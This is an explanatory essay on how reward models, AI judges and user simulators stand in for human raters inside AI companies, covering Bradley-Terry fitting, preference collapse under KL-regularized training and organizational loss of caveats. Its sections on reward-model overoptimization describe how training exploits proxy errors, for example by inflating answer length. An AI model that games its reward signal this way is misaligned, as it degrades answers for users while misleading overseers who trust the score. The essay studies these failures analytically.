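# How learned preference models come to replace the people they summarize inside organizations

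## What preference models are and where organizations use them

A preference model is a computer model that predicts what people would choose, approve or do. AI companies build these models because they need far more human opinions than they can collect. They use them to train chatbots, to decide whether a new version is good enough to release, and to guess what customers want. Each model stands in for particular people, such as customers, expert reviewers or raters (people paid to compare, grade or label a system's outputs). Using a model saves a great deal of time and money. The risk is that a company makes decisions without asking these people but still treats the model's predictions as their opinions.

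Very little research looks directly at how people inside AI companies make these decisions. The main public evidence on where preference models are used is the companies' own published descriptions of their training and testing procedures.

### Why human judgment runs short

A program can check some of a chatbot's work, such as whether a math answer matches the key or code passes its tests. Nobody has a program that checks whether a condolence letter is tactful, so developers have to rely on people for tasks like that. They could ask people to write ideal answers for the chatbot to copy, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this prohibitively expensive at scale, and people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. Developers therefore usually show raters two answers to the same question and ask which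 they prefer.

People make even comparisons more slowly than training uses them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a public base model into an assistant in eight stages, the last of which works on open-ended answers. Each round of that stage generates five answers to each of 768 prompts (a prompt is the text a user types), and all 3,840 answers need a score. A rater who spent one minute per answer would need 64 hours for a single round, and the version the team kept came from iteration 29. The shortage is worse where judging takes a specialist, as with summaries of medical records. Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert review of such summaries is slow and expensive.

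Developers collect some human judgments, fit a preference model to them, and use the model to supply the rest. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that developers still need some human feedback, because the scores should reflect human preferences, but try to ask for it less often to save money. The name for the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a little misleading because most of the feedback during training comes from the model.

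The *target* is what an organization wants to know or achieve, and the *proxy* is what it measures. If the target is whether users find an answer helpful, the model's score is a proxy. The score is usually more than one step from the target, because the model is fitted to raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for users' views.

### What goes in and what comes out

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Developers then train a language model to maximize that number. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers typically build a reward model by taking a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a number, and adjusting the whole until the answers that raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Only the gap between two scores is meaningful.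 When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public collections of human comparisons, the rejected answers in one collection averaged 12.08, while the preferred answers in another averaged −4.23. That doesn't make the rejected answers better, because the scale has no common zero point across the collections. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Reward models also don't suit every kind of question. The Amazon team left out prompts with complicated instructions at this stage because the reward model could not score the answers reliably.

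An *AI judge* is a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare outputs in place of a human rater. It receives grading instructions, a user's question and, usually, two answers, then returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions from a chat test called MT-Bench. The instructions tell the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity, disregard the length and order of the answers, and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. Much of the appeal is that nearly the same instructions would work for a human rater, but a team can change its criteria by editing a paragraph, without recruiting or retraining anyone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats agreement between these verdicts and human judgments as an assumption that needs examining.

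A *user simulator* plays the part of a user, customer or survey respondent. The toolkit in *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), for example, is for testing systems that make recommendations in conversation. The simulator's input is a description of the task, what the imaginary person is looking for, the conversation so far and, optionally, a persona. Its output is the person's next message. One variant first uses a separate prompt to decide whether the person would continue the conversation. Developers use simulators to produce training conversations, as practice partners during training, and for testing, according to *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025).

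Unlike a reward model or an AI judge, a simulator produces behavior rather than a verdict, so something else has to grade the resulting conversation. The choice of simulator can greatly affect that grade. Chang and colleagues tested four assistants on Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and changed only the model that played the customer. One assistant's success rate on retail tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7 percent. The ranking of the four assistants was more stable than their scores, though the leader on airline tasks changed. Since these success rates depend partly on the simulated customer, it would help to know which simulated customer is most like a real one. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons between simulated and human users remain scarce.

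Reward models began in research on machines that act in physical or simulated environments, where hand-written goals had proved awkward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) traces their use in language to research showing that a model fitted to pairwise comparisons of summaries could both evaluate summaries and train a system to write them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, later reduced the need for human labels further by using AI feedback guided by written principles. User simulators also predate large language models, and engineers had long used them to test recommender systems and dialogue systems for tasks such as booking.

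### One update, from training to product research

Suppose a company's chatbot is long-winded, and a team sets out to make it briefer without making it less useful.

The team begins with the training signal. Raters compare thousands of pairs of answers, and the team fits a reward model to their choices. Then the chatbot generates answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, repeating the process many times. No person sees most of the answers, so the raters' opinions reach the chatbot only as the reward model represents them. Real companies mix several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and adds that the weighting of these signals shapes the resulting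 behavior. People set that weighting once for a very large number of answers.

The team's candidate must then pass *launch gates*, the checks required before a product or model is released. The first are normally *offline evaluations*, tests run on stored prompts or data without live users. The team might give 500 past questions to the old and new versions and have an AI judge pick the better answer to each. The result is a win rate, say 58 percent for the new version. To test longer conversations, the team can use a simulator to play the user. In the safety tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, policy experts specify the persona, aims and tactics of a fictitious user, another Claude model generates that user's messages, and the conversations are graded against a rubric for each area of risk.

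Developers can also test a new model on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which engineers take recent conversations, delete the older model's reply, have the candidate model write a new one, and use automated graders to estimate how often the candidate misbehaves. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, more than any review staff could have read.

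If the candidate gets through, the team runs an *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. This brings actual people back into the process, but as counts. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If a user finds the shorter answers curt but neither clicks nor leaves, none of these measures changes. The results of an A/B test are therefore still a proxy, even though the test isn't a preference model. OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time talking to each candidate, in what it informally calls "vibe checks", where they can raise objections that no metric covers.

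Product research goes on all the time, and simulated users can take part in it. A team deciding whether to add a button that expands a short answer could recruit twenty customers and watch them use a prototype, or it could write twenty personas and have a simulator work through the prototype by the afternoon. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) cites studies that support using simulated users, including one in which a simulated user produced a substantial amount of usability feedback that human users had not. It also mentions a proposal to have simulated users fill in surveys about their experience, but says that little research exists on getting quantitative findings this way.

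The imaginary team may end up with three favorable results that look like separate confirmations. How separate they are depends on the models used. If the judge, the simulator, and perhaps the reward model's starting point all came from one company's language models, a blind spot shared by those models would go undetected at every stage. Chang and colleagues trained against one developer's reward model and used another developer's model as the judge in their final comparison, which should help somewhat, although the judge is still a model.

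### Delegation and replacement

There is nothing wrong with any of this in itself. Somebody or something has to score 3,840 answers a round, and it won't be people. What matters is whether people keep any hold on the result. In legitimate *delegation*, the model does the bulk of the judging, people go on checking part of its work, and what they find can change the decision. *Replacement* is harder to pin down, because nobody can look up what an organization believes about its own metrics. It is more practical to define it by things an outsider with access to the documents and meetings could observe:

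- (a) Decisions cite the score and not the people. The launch memo gives a win rate of 58 percent, and nothing in it mentions what any rater or user thought.
- (b) The organization collects no fresh human judgment. The last human labels date from when somebody built or validated the model.
- (c) When the score and people disagree, the people must justify themselves. This was the position of the expert testers who had misgivings about OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, when the metrics looked good.

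Kim describes a common route to (b). A team collects expert ratings on a convenient sample and measures how well an AI judge agrees with them. If agreement clears some threshold, the team treats the judge as a valid replacement and stops using the expert ratings. But agreement is uneven. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 1 is perfect, so the average could look acceptable even if the judge was nearly useless on some important dimensions. A one-time check also covers only the answers that existed at the time, and the chatbot keeps changing. Kim instead proposes having experts keep rating a planned subsample, treating their ratings as the quantity of interest, and using the AI judge's ratings to supplement them.

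Anthropic's safety tests look more like delegation. After the grading, policy experts read transcripts and reported patterns in the model's conduct, such as sometimes relaxing a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The company also still uses crowd workers to choose between outputs. In a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. It is reasonable to doubt results from simulated people, but here the doubt also favored the company.

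OpenAI compares its forecasts from replayed conversations with real traffic after release, and they were typically off by a factor of 1.5. This is a serious check that most offline evaluations never get. But OpenAI applies the same measurements before and after release, so the comparison tests whether replayed conversations resemble real ones. It doesn't show whether a person reading them would agree with the graders.

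The Amazon recipe shows sign (b) in a pure form. Its last stage takes prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences but does not train on the preferences themselves. The reward model supplies every score, and the team commissioned no new human annotation. I would not call this full replacement, because the aim was a recipe that others could reproduce cheaply, and Chang and colleagues warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

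The three signs differ in how much they prove. Sign (a) alone may be shorthand, since an engineer who quotes a win rate may well have the human ratings too. Sign (b) is the easiest to establish, because an annotation budget or the date on the newest label can show it. Sign (c) appears only when there is a disagreement to settle, and an organization that has stopped asking people will have few disagreements. An organization can show all three signs and still have an accurate score, since raters get tired and contradict one another, and a good model may predict users' reactions better than a few hurried raters do. But it no longer has a way to check whether the score is right.

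## How many human judgments become one score, and what training does to it

Developers fit a reward model to thousands of choices between pairs of answers, and the model then gives each answer a single score. Each step loses some information, and training then optimizes strongly for what remains. For example, in one pair from the company that wants a briefer chatbot, A is a short answer and B is a longer answer to the same question.

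*Commensuration* is the sociological term for turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) argues that this changes what people pay attention to. A common scale lets people compare things they otherwise couldn't, but whatever has no place on it tends to drop out of the discussion. Law school rankings do this to schools, and a reward model does it to accuracy, tact, brevity and caution by combining them into one number. The designer of a ranking has to pick the weights, but a reward model's fitting procedure infers them from the raters' choices, so nobody decides how many saved words make up for one missing caveat.

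Most of the evidence on reward models comes from mathematics and from experiments on models that are usually much smaller than the ones companies now sell. The evidence on what expert labels leave out comes from a hospital.

### From opinions to labels

The company has to decide whose opinions to collect, and it usually chooses a professional workforce. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether preferences expressed as part of a job carry over to users, and whether labeling hundreds of pairs in a row shifts the preferences themselves. Both are open questions. The ratings certainly leave out the user's situation, because a rater comparing A and B didn't ask the question and won't have to act on the answer.

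Raters also work from written guidelines. Lambert reports in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that the company and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, which people outside the lab normally don't see. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. If the guidelines tell raters to favor complete answers, a rater who picks the more complete answer may like it better or may just be following the guidelines, and the label is the same either way. The data therefore mix the raters' preferences with the policy of whoever wrote the guidelines, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

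Raters then choose between two answers. Some interfaces have a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's raters for early versions of Claude used eight points and no tie, so they had to lean one way even when they saw no difference. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the model. A rater who found A slightly better then counts the same as one who thought B was dangerous. The label also omits the reason for the choice and whether either answer was any good, since two bad answers still produce a winner.

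Information about disagreement is also usually lost at this stage. If only one rater sees a pair, nobody learns whether another would have chosen differently. If several see it, developers typically pool their choices without recording who made which, so nobody can tell whether the raters who made the same choice had something else in common.

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Developers often call expert labels "ground truth", the answers they treat as correct when training and testing a tool. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major U.S. hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Every tool had high accuracy when measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the managers tried it out. As the managers looked for an explanation, they began to confront how uncertain the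 labels were. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the experts' "know-what", the conclusion that goes into the label, from their "know-how", the practices they use to deal with uncertainty while reaching that conclusion. Because a label records only the conclusion, a tool can match the labels very well and still fall short of the work that the experts do.

Levina, Lebovitz and Lifshitz-Assaf add in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* that the study lasted 11 months, and they warn that leaders without AI expertise may be tempted to rely on the headline figures in sales materials. The hospital's tools weren't reward models, so the parallel is an inference. Still, a good editor judging A and B would want to know who was asking and why before deciding how much detail to include, but the interface accepts only a click.

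### Turning choices into a score

Developers usually convert the choices into scores with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect the strengths imperfectly. If rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows. The standard penalty for bad predictions, which Lambert derives in *Reward Modeling*, is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) for each comparison. It is small when the chosen answer has a much higher score and large when the rejected one does. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

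Say 100 raters compare the two answers, and 60 choose the short one. With no gap between the scores, the average penalty is 0.693. A gap of 1 in favor of A is too confident, since it predicts that 73 raters would choose A, and the penalty rises to 0.713. The minimum, 0.673, is at a gap of 0.405, which is the logarithm of 60/40 and makes the predicted share exactly 60 percent. (A real reward model is a neural network that fits many thousands of pairs at once, so the gap for this pair would also depend on what raters did with similar ones.)

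The score gap depends on how many raters chose A, not on how much they cared. Suppose 60 of 100 raters chose A. All 100 may have found the answers nearly identical and chosen almost at random, with a slight lean towards A. Or the 60 may have mildly liked saving ten seconds, while the other 40 badly needed a warning that only B contained. The gap is 0.405 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the raters shared a preference with some noise, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, or had different needs.

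Training also reproduces human choices imperfectly. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75 percent in the well-known early studies. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a small open reward model and one of its training datasets, a public collection of 160,800 pairs of answers. Training on the collection raised the model's agreement with the human choices from 57 to 74 percent. On the other 26 percent of pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human had rejected, including 8 percent that an earlier version, not yet trained on the collection, had ranked correctly.

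Some of these mismatches probably come from flawed labels. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same pairs. It agreed with the human on only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human both before and after training, compared with 86 percent of those where the reward model had agreed both times. Ambiguous or careless labels would produce this pattern, but so would a similar standard of helpfulness in both models that some people don't share. The second possibility is a concern for a company that uses an AI judge to check its reward model, because the judge could confirm the reward model's scores on the very pairs where both disagree with the raters.

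### When raters want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college, and some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, a U.S. aid program for low-income students. If most customers come from high-income families, most of the feedback will favor leaving the grant out, and the chatbot will learn to mention it less.

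In a made-up example, 80 percent of students are high-income. Mentioning the grant annoys each of them, a loss of 1 point, and gives each low-income student a benefit of 10 points. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points per student, so mentioning the grant does more good than harm. But 80 percent of students prefer the answer without it, so that answer scores higher by log(80/20), or 1.386. The scores put the two answers in the wrong order, even though every student reported honestly and the model fitted the data perfectly.

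With more than two answers, the top score can go to an answer that the majority likes less than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60 percent of the time and C 60 percent of the time, for an average of 60 percent. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. If C, which is nobody's favorite, were removed, A would score higher than B. So the order of two answers can depend on which other answers were in the pool, and hardly anyone who reads the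 scores will know which those were. The Borda count also gives raters who want to influence the outcome a reason to misreport their preferences.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary fitting does produce the right order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The order can be wrong when hidden context affects some answers much more than others, as with the grant. Counting strong feelings in full would not always be wise, since it could give control to the people with the most extreme views.

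Developers can at least detect some of the problem. The same study has the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The researchers tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model that information. The answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent with the harmlessness data alone, but 53 percent with the combined data, a sign that something outside the text was influencing the choices. Scoring each answer cautiously, near the bottom of its range, also made the reward model less likely to favor harmful answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the method reduced the rate to 13.4 percent, compared with 25.1 percent for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on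 helpfulness fell by only two points.

### Values that no rater supplied

The raters aren't the only influence on the score. Lambert and colleagues list, among the field's working assumptions, that a reward model holds only the preferences in the data developers collected for it. They had reason to doubt this, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text.

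In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer in the vocabulary. Two of the models, identified in earlier work, came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom".

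Across ten leading open reward models and 54 versions of the questions, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, while models built on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data to test whether enough human preferences would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 or more, it largely disappeared for Llama and Gemma, but reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's pair showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team used a method designed to preserve more of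 the original language model.

One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs a chatbot writes. The researchers trained only small reward models themselves, and they didn't train any chatbots against the scores. Still, a company that switches its reward model to a different base model may change what it rewards even if it keeps every human label the same, and nobody would find the change by looking through the labels.

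### How training turns 60 percent into 98

So far the team has only a score. Training a chatbot on it does something further, which would happen even if the score represented the raters perfectly. The standard objective has two parts:

maximize the average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty weight β (beta) sets how much a given distance reduces the reward. Developers include the penalty because a chatbot trained to maximize reward without it may drift into text that the reward model scores very inaccurately.

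This objective has a known best solution, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examine in detail in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In the ideal new model, the probability of each answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds of answer A over answer B are therefore the starting odds times exp((rA − rB)/β).

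If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the gap of 0.405 from the 60/40 split produces odds of exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The chatbot then gives the short answer 98.3 percent of the time. With β at 1, it would give the short answer 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. Engineers choose β to keep training stable, but it also determines how much of the minority's preference survives. In the college example, with the same β and the same even start, the chatbot would mention the Pell Grant in about one in a million answers.

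The result also depends on the starting model. A model that initially gave the short answer only 1 percent of the time would give it 37 percent of the time after the same training, even though most raters prefer it. Lopsided starting points seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers from two open models and found that the starting model often made one answer vastly more likely than the other, possibly because longer texts have lower probabilities. They call the extreme outcome, in which a minority preference practically vanishes, *preference collapse*. They propose a different penalty that would make the chatbot's probabilities match the raters' split. In their experiments, it reduced the mismatch by 29 percent on one model and 41 percent on the other.

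Whether 98.3 percent is a mistake depends on what the model is used for. If the chatbot can't tell which users want the longer answer, always giving the short one satisfies 60 percent of them. Matching the split by giving the short answer at random 60 percent of the time would satisfy only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). That is a reasonable case for going with the majority, but it means the same 40 percent lose every time. And once the chatbot has nearly stopped writing long answers, new comparisons between its own outputs will rarely include one, so the company collects little new evidence about the people who wanted them. Matching the split matters more when someone uses the model to find out what people think. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where the owner needs to know how many customers prefer each,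 not just which is more popular.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

These calculations treat the reward model as accurate. In practice it has errors, and training favors the outputs it overrates. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while the target gets worse. People had often seen this, but measuring it with human raters was expensive because tracing a curve takes a very large number of judgments.

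In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the expense of human labels by using a large reward model in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, as reward models are normally trained on human judgments. They then optimized against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

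They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, the usual training method. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, doesn't change the chatbot at all: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, they found that the gold score closely followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
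- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on such things as the size of the reward model. In both formulas, a describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and b how strongly the errors pull the other way. The researchers had worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, true quality is d − 0.25d². It peaks at 1 when d = 2 and falls back to zero, its level before optimization, when d = 4. The KL distance for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each d corresponds to a number of answers, n. The table assumes for simplicity that the small reward model's score equals d. In the experiments, that score eventually rose roughly in proportion to d.

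| Answers to pick from | d, and the reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these invented constants, a company takes little risk by picking the best of 16 answers, and no company would generate 24 million. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it changes the model step by step and can move it much further from where it started.

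Gao and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The first is random error in the reward model's scores. If it accounts for half of their variation, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better, because choosing high scores also favors answers whose scores were raised by chance. Under the usual assumptions about noise, this shrinks the gains without reversing them. The researchers attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Perhaps longer answers were better throughout those data, so the model learned to reward length. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the rule no longer holds for them. The researchers had seen such excess length in their other experiments.

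Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't achieve a better true score for a given distance, though the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings. They also calculate that refitting the reward model on fresh labels during training should delay the decline.

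Developers have since adopted methods that train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

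These experiments are fairly old, and the 2022 ones used versions of GPT-3, so the constants are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models wouldn't remove a limitation in the design. Gao and colleagues measured how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and they point out that this leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. The 2024 study likewise used GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Two of the standard measurements of what happens when a model replaces human judges therefore used a model's scores as the reference. That was a sensible way to save money, but it probably makes the problem look smaller than it is, because real raters' labels add errors of their own.

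### Testing the reward model itself

One response is to test reward models before using them. The public benchmarks RewardBench and RewardBench 2 measure how often a reward model gives the highest score to the best of the prepared answers to a prompt. Companies and researchers use the resulting rankings to choose a reward model, so it matters whether a high rank leads to a better chatbot.

The evidence so far is that a reward model's benchmark score often doesn't predict the quality of the system trained with it. Lambert calls accuracy on these benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy". *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) surveys the research and describes the correlation between benchmark scores and the trained system's quality as poor, citing several studies from 2024 and 2025. One study in the survey found that pessimistic evaluations, which give more weight to where a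 reward model does badly, predict that quality better than an average does.

A reward model's benchmark score is probably only weakly linked to the behavior of the chatbot trained on it, because the benchmark counts only whether the better answer wins, while training also uses the size of the gap. Suppose A is the better answer, and one reward model scores it 0.405 above B while another scores it 0.1 above. Both are correct on the benchmark. But if β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with the first model makes it give A 98 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the second. Gehrmann criticizes RewardBench 2 for not testing whether the sizes of scores are meaningful.

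A benchmark also uses a fixed set of answers, so it can miss overoptimization, which happens on new answers that training produces because the reward model scores them too highly. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues compared all ranked near the top of RewardBench, yet they differed in whether they scored love or freedom higher.

Testing reward models is still useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on unseen comparisons held up equally well under optimization, regardless of size, though their test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs. A company would probably learn more from a test on its own prompts and its own chatbot's answers than from a public ranking. Even an easy test helps, because a reward model that fails it isn't worth training on.

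### Assumptions and faults from older fields

Lambert and colleagues trace the idea that a higher score means a better answer through several fields, each of which had its own reasons for it. In the late eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed weighing all of life's pleasures and pains on a single scale. In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, a single number for each outcome can represent them. The theorem covers only one person's preferences, but a reward model combines many people's. Lambert adds that the conditions mostly fail for labelers anyway, because their preferences drift while they label and depend on how the interface presents the choice.

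Reinforcement learning took its mathematics from control engineering, where the goal might be to keep a machine steady with as little energy as possible. An engineer can write that goal down exactly, so a better score means a better result. When developers applied the same methods to language, they replaced the known goal with an estimate of human preferences but kept the assumption that more reward means better behavior. The method has helped produce useful chatbots, but the mathematical guarantees from the older fields don't carry over, so a company has to check whether a higher score was an improvement.

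Researchers working on reward models largely ignored what others had already learned from *evaluation metrics*, programs that translation and summarization researchers have long used to grade text automatically. Early metrics counted the words a text shared with a human-written reference, and systems trained to maximize them produced clumsy text full of the right words. Gehrmann argues that reward models do the same job as these metrics and repeat their faults, such as rewarding length, a confident tone, or style over substance. In his citation analysis, fewer than 10 percent of the papers each field cited came from the other.

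To show that the separation has a downside, Gehrmann ran a small translation metric from 2022 on the hard part of a multilingual reward-model benchmark. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86 percent of the time, against 80 and 79 percent for two much larger language models. On translations from Chinese into English, it was right only 59 percent of the time, against their 77 and 76 percent. These results show that reward-model researchers should have included the metric in their tests, but not that it is better overall.

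In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, gave the same verdict 89 percent of the time, while human raters had agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. But both models matched the human labels less well than an older, specially trained metric did, so their high agreement with each other was evidently not a sign that they were right.

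Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but not to merge. Once developers train on a measure, it becomes a worse measure of the result, so they need a different one for evaluation.

### When the score is the only instrument

Suppose the team with the long-winded chatbot has no measure of quality except its reward model's score. The reward model has learned to score short answers highly, and training has moved past the point where shorter is better. In the table's terms, going from the best of 147 answers to the best of 60,000 raises the score from 2.00 to 3.16, while true quality falls by a third. The team's chart makes this look like the most successful stretch of the project. It shows no sign of the decline, because the same errors that make the answers worse also raise the score.

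To find out that quality has fallen, the team needs information that didn't come through the reward model. The most direct way to get it is to show the new answers to people and ask them again. Looking at the chart more carefully won't help, and scoring more answers with the same reward model only makes the average more precise. A second model helps to the extent that its errors are different, which the team can't establish by checking that the two models agree.

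## How the qualifications disappear as a score travels

The engineers who build a preference model usually know a lot about its weaknesses. The people who approve a release see the same score but often know much less about those weaknesses. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because each person who passes the score on leaves out some of what they know, usually for a sensible reason, and after a few steps only the score is left.

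The evidence for the separate steps comes from missile guidance, accounting experiments, companies that run A/B tests, and a study of simulated shoppers.

### From the engineer's notes to the dashboard

Suppose an engineer on the chatbot team calculates the 58 percent win rate for the briefer version. The engineer writes in the notes that an AI judge preferred the new answer on 290 of 500 stored questions, that the judge agreed with raters on 70 percent of pairs when the team last checked, and that nobody has tested whether its mistakes favor short answers.

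With 500 questions, the ordinary margin of error is about 4 points either way, but the judge's mistakes matter far more. If the judge also disagrees with people on 30 percent of these pairs, and every mistake favors the new version, then people prefer the new version on only 28 percent of the questions (58 − 30). If every mistake goes the other way, they prefer it on 88 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the engineer's evidence doesn't show that people prefer the new version at all.

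The engineer's manager then writes in the launch memo that the new version wins 58 percent of comparisons. In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called this step *uncertainty absorption*: people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on only the conclusion. Recipients can choose not to believe it, but they can rarely check it because they don't have the evidence. The memo is true, but the win rate looks more certain to its readers than it did to the engineer.

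Next, somebody shortens the name. "Win rate against the previous version, according to an AI judge" doesn't fit at the top of a column, so the column becomes "user preference". Something similar has happened to a technical term in product testing. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines a "surrogate index" as a prediction of a long-run outcome from short-run measures and background facts about users. But practitioners in the study also used the term for any estimate of a long-run effect calculated from short-run effects. The simplest such estimate is the short-run effect itself, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. If briefer answers raise visits by 2 percent in a fortnight and the team assumes that half the gain will last, it can report a long-run gain of 1 percent. Specialists who know about the loose usage may not be misled, but a manager who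 has only heard the formal definition could easily think that somebody had fitted a statistical model to long-run data.

Naming a score with an everyday word can also change what people mean by that word. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) quotes an older warning that once scientists have a scale for a property, they usually alter their concept of the property to match the scale, and may lose what the everyday word conveyed. In everyday speech, an answer that users find curt isn't high quality. But after a team has called the judge's verdicts "quality" for a year, someone who calls a curt but high-scoring answer poor may sound confused.

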